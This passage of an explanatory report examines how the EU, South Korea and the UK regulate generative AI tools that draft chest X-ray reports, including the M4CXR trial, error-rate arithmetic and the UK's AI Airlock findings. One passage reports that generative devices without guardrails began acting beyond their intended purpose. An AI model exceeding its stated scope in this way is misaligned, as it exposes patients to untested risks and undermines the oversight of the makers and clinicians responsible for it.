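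The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI in every sector. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Most diagnostic imaging software meets both conditions. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing from the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that only the narrow group of devices that makers can certify themselves may fall outside this category. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), which describes the official guidance on the two laws, points out that being high-risk under the AI Act doesn't change a device's MDR class.

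The MDR requires the clinical evidence. According to COMPAMED's *AI Medical Devices*, the AI Act does not explicitly mention clinical evaluation but adds requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A maker can use one quality system and one technical file for both laws if they cover every requirement of each. The right-hand column of this table is an illustration, not official guidance.

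| Duty in the AI Act | What the law asks | What it could mean for a drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | A suitable level of accuracy, with the levels and measures stated in the instructions for use | Rates of omissions and false alarms for each finding |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Output that users can interpret, and instructions that describe the system's limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people | Separate results for very old patients |
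| Human oversight (Article 14) | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | A way to discard a draft and dictate the report from scratch |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collection and analysis of performance data for as long as the product is in use | Regular re-reading of a random sample of signed reports |

Article 15 does not specify which measure to use or set a minimum score. A maker could state that 96% of its draft reports were acceptable, and a radiologist would still not know how many of the other 4% involved a collapsed lung. Technical standards may eventually specify which figures makers must publish. The European Parliament cites the need to have such standards in place as a reason for postponing the duties.

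The Act requires that users can interpret the output and that the instructions describe any features that help to explain it, but it doesn't require a heat map or written reasoning. Not prescribing a method is probably sensible, because explanations often made doctors more willing to accept wrong advice. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI, but this right generally doesn't cover medical devices, so a patient could not use it to ask how a model drafted an X-ray report.

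Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias, but awareness alone is probably weak protection, since even the experienced readers in the NHS mammography experiment were prone to it. A notified body could ask for a reader study with planted omissions to show that oversight works, though the Act doesn't specify one.

### The new European dates

Makers of diagnostic software don't yet have to meet these high-risk duties. The EU published the first formal amendments to the AI Act on 24 July 2026, and they took effect three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for "stand-alone" high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

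Here, "stand-alone" refers to AI in fields such as employment, education and border control. A report-drafting program that runs on its own computer is still a medical device, so the 2028 date applies to it. This is a year later than the original Act set for such products.

According to Taylor Wessing, besides a delay, MedTech Europe and other industry groups wanted the AI requirements to apply to medical devices only through the MDR, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction. The final compromise kept medical devices under both the AI Act and the MDR. The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, but this should make little difference to diagnostic software, which is usually the device itself.

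A product already on sale when the high-risk duties start can have a grace period that lasts until its design changes significantly. A company that launched a drafting tool in July 2028 could avoid the duties until its first major redesign. Developers often replace generative models, so the grace period might be short. Until it ends, European hospitals will depend on the MDR's clinical evaluation and on whatever error rates the maker chooses to publish.

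### South Korea's guideline

South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act took effect in January 2025. That month, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety issued a guideline on generative AI devices that includes case studies and explains how to prepare an application, according to its presentation to an international forum of device regulators (MFDS, 2025). The guideline also sets out methods for evaluating safety, performance and clinical results, according to MDREX's *2025 MFDS Medical Device Policy Briefing* (2025). Manufacturers therefore had guidance specific to generative AI devices more than a year before the FDA published its discussion paper.

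The ministry had already given generative AI as an example of a device that is difficult to evaluate by testing the product alone, in slides from the same forum (IMDRF, 2024). It planned to put more weight on the company's responsibility and product management, to use real-world evidence before and after sale, and to simplify approval of changes that a maker has specified in advance, much as the FDA does.

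In August 2026 the ministry followed this up with a guideline for certifying companies (Cho [조], 2026, *식약처, AI 디지털의료기기 우수 관리체계 인증 가이드라인 마련*). It sets criteria in four areas, including safety management and controls on the AI. A well-run company is more likely to notice when a model update goes wrong, but a radiologist could not learn from a certificate how often the drafts are wrong.

South Korea also has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. It counts medical devices among "high-impact" uses of AI and calls for a plan to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. Like the European rule, it doesn't prescribe a type of explanation.

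### The trial behind M4CXR

Deepnoid trained M4CXR on more than 10 million chest X-rays with their reports. The model covers 41 types of finding and writes a draft in 2.3 seconds on average. The ministry approved the trial plan in August 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Deepnoid Receives MFDS Approval for Clinical Trial Plan of Generative AI 'M4CXR'* describes a retrospective trial involving Kangbuk Samsung Hospital and Boramae Medical Center. Deepnoid had finished the trial by late November. The ministry then approved M4CXR as a Class 3 device, the second-highest of South Korea's four risk classes, and Deepnoid announced the approval on 26 June 2026.

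The trial compared the rate of incorrect diagnoses in M4CXR's drafts with the rate in radiologists' reports. Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*, reports that the drafts were non-inferior overall, at every hospital, in every age group, and among outpatients, inpatients, emergency patients and people having health checks. The company's announcement, as Kim reports it, doesn't give the number of cases or the error rates. It also omits the non-inferiority margin, so a hospital can't tell how large a difference the trial would have accepted.

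Deepnoid has also reported that 96.6% of M4CXR's drafts and 97.6% of radiologists' reports were acceptable, according to Cho (조, 2026), in *촤우식 딥노이드 "의료 AI 선도기업 될 것"…M4CXR 상용화가 출발점*, a report on the launch. It isn't clear whether these figures come from the same trial. At these rates, 34 of every 1,000 drafts were unacceptable, about 40% more than the 24 of every 1,000 radiologists' reports.

Whether a difference of that size counts as "non-inferior" depends on the margin. By the formula used earlier for a US trial, a study with an error rate of 2.4% would need about 2,900 reports in each group to test a margin of one percentage point, but only about 320 for a margin of three points. A trial that used the same X-rays for both groups might need fewer. Even if a trial succeeded with the wider margin, drafts could still be wrong more than twice as often as radiologists (up to 5.4% against 2.4%).

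A single rate of incorrect diagnoses also does not distinguish omissions from false alarms. AuntMinnie reported that KARA-CXR, another Korean drafting model, had a sensitivity of 81.2% and a specificity of 81%, compared with 59.4% and 93.6% for the radiologists' reports, so the model had a lower rate of omissions but a higher rate of false alarms. Applied to 1,000 X-rays in two hypothetical settings, those rates give the following errors.

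| Setting | Reports by | Missed abnormalities | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health checks, 5% abnormal | KARA-CXR | 9 | 181 | 190 |
| Health checks, 5% abnormal | Radiologists | 20 | 61 | 81 |
| Emergency department, 50% abnormal | KARA-CXR | 94 | 95 | 189 |
| Emergency department, 50% abnormal | Radiologists | 203 | 32 | 235 |

The radiologists make fewer total errors in health checks and the model makes fewer in the emergency department, although the model misses fewer abnormalities in both settings. Deepnoid's separate results for each setting address part of this problem, but a hospital would still need separate counts of missed abnormalities and false alarms.

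Press reports have also put M4CXR's hallucination rate below 0.2%. BizHankook's *Beyond Interpretation to Judgment* repeats the figure without a source or a definition. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low would require checking about 1,500 of the model's reports and finding no hallucinations.

### How Korean radiologists expect to use it

Kim Sung-hyun, who heads a Korean radiology centre and spoke at the launch, thinks M4CXR does somewhat worse than the company's figure of 96.6%. He said it pinpoints abnormalities as well as a second- or third-year resident. He had advised Deepnoid on the product, so he had little reason to understate its quality. He listed hallucinations, over-reliance and the lack of legal standards for missed findings as unsolved problems.

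He finds the sorting of normal X-rays most valuable. About 95 of every 100 health-check films are normal, he said, so a radiologist who trusted the software to filter them out would have only five left to read. This would save far more time than editing drafts, but nobody would check the filtered films. If the software missed a tenth of the abnormal films, five people in every thousand would get a wrong all-clear.

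The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology was more cautious about an earlier product, KARA-CXR. For the society's 2025 position statement, *Artificial intelligence-driven drafting of chest X-ray reports*, 20 specialists tried the tool on 60 cases and then answered a survey. A summary on jryoungw's personal blog, *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, reports positive consensus on only two questions, both about health screening. The specialists rated the tool reliable for screening and accepted its use for that purpose in hospitals with radiologists, as long as a radiologist validated every report. They reached no positive consensus for emergency rooms, wards or intensive care. Sixty cases are too few to measure rare errors, and M4CXR may be better, but requiring a radiologist to read every film rules out the largest time saving.

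Under current Korean law, the doctor who approves the final report is responsible for a misdiagnosis, according to a lawyer quoted by BizHankook. This already matters in practice, as Deepnoid had signed up a third university hospital for its AI X-ray report generator by September (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Supplies AI X-Ray Report Generation Solution*).

### What the UK's AI Airlock tested

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test AI devices together to see where current rules fall short. The MHRA states that selection for the programme is not regulatory approval. The pilot included five technologies, and a second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, included seven.

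The radiology product in the pilot was Philips's AutoImpression. MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* explains that the model summarises findings written by the radiologist and doesn't interpret the scan. Summarising is easier than interpreting, and its errors are easier to catch because the radiologist has just written the source text. Philips and the MHRA used AutoImpression to study whether synthetic data, such as invented "what-if" patients, could replace real cases that are hard to collect. That would help with rare emergencies, but synthetic cases can contain only the difficulties that somebody thought to include.

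The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes two other pilot cases. AutoMedica worked on reducing hallucinations and run-to-run variation in a language model that uses medical guidelines, and OncoFlow worked on the trade-off between explainability and clinical performance. Such a trade-off would mean that requiring more explainability could make a product less accurate. The MHRA has set no requirement on this, and its workshop report on explainability, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, is explicitly not formal policy.

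The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* found that, without guardrails, generative devices began to do things beyond their intended purpose. Device law depends on the purpose the maker states. If a tool that summarises a radiologist's findings began to suggest its own diagnoses, it would be doing a riskier job than the one its maker had tested. The report also calls for adequate human oversight and clinically meaningful limits on planned updates.

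The Airlock's results are weak evidence about any single product. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves, with the agency advising on methods. The agency's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the pilot tests as only a snapshot of each company's longer validation work.

The main new British rules apply to all devices. Since 16 June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor their products in use and report incidents, as iatroX's *AI Airlock, MHRA & clinicians* describes. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark for now, so evidence that satisfies a European notified body can be enough to sell a product in Britain. Any rules specific to AI are likely to follow the advice of a National Commission, which is using the Airlock's findings. In July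 2026, the MHRA published the responses to a call for evidence, and the Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports more than 700 contributors, from patients to industry bodies.

### What the Korean and US regulators have had to judge

The M4CXR trial, as published, fits retrospective evaluation, the least demanding of the FDA's five proposed forms of clinical confirmation. It also resembles the standalone studies that US makers run for older detection software, except that it compared M4CXR with radiologists rather than with a fixed pass mark.

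Aidoc can't yet sell First Read in the United States, but its test of the product measured the errors of clinicians who used the drafts. That is closer to what a hospital needs to know than a comparison of unedited drafts with radiologists' reports. The Korean approval therefore doesn't show that M4CXR has stronger evidence than the American products.

Nothing published about the M4CXR trial shows whether radiologists correct the model's draft reports or miss findings the drafts leave out. The university hospitals now buying M4CXR could find out by keeping every unedited draft, recording which findings the radiologist changed, and having a second radiologist re-read a random sample of the signed reports without seeing the drafts.
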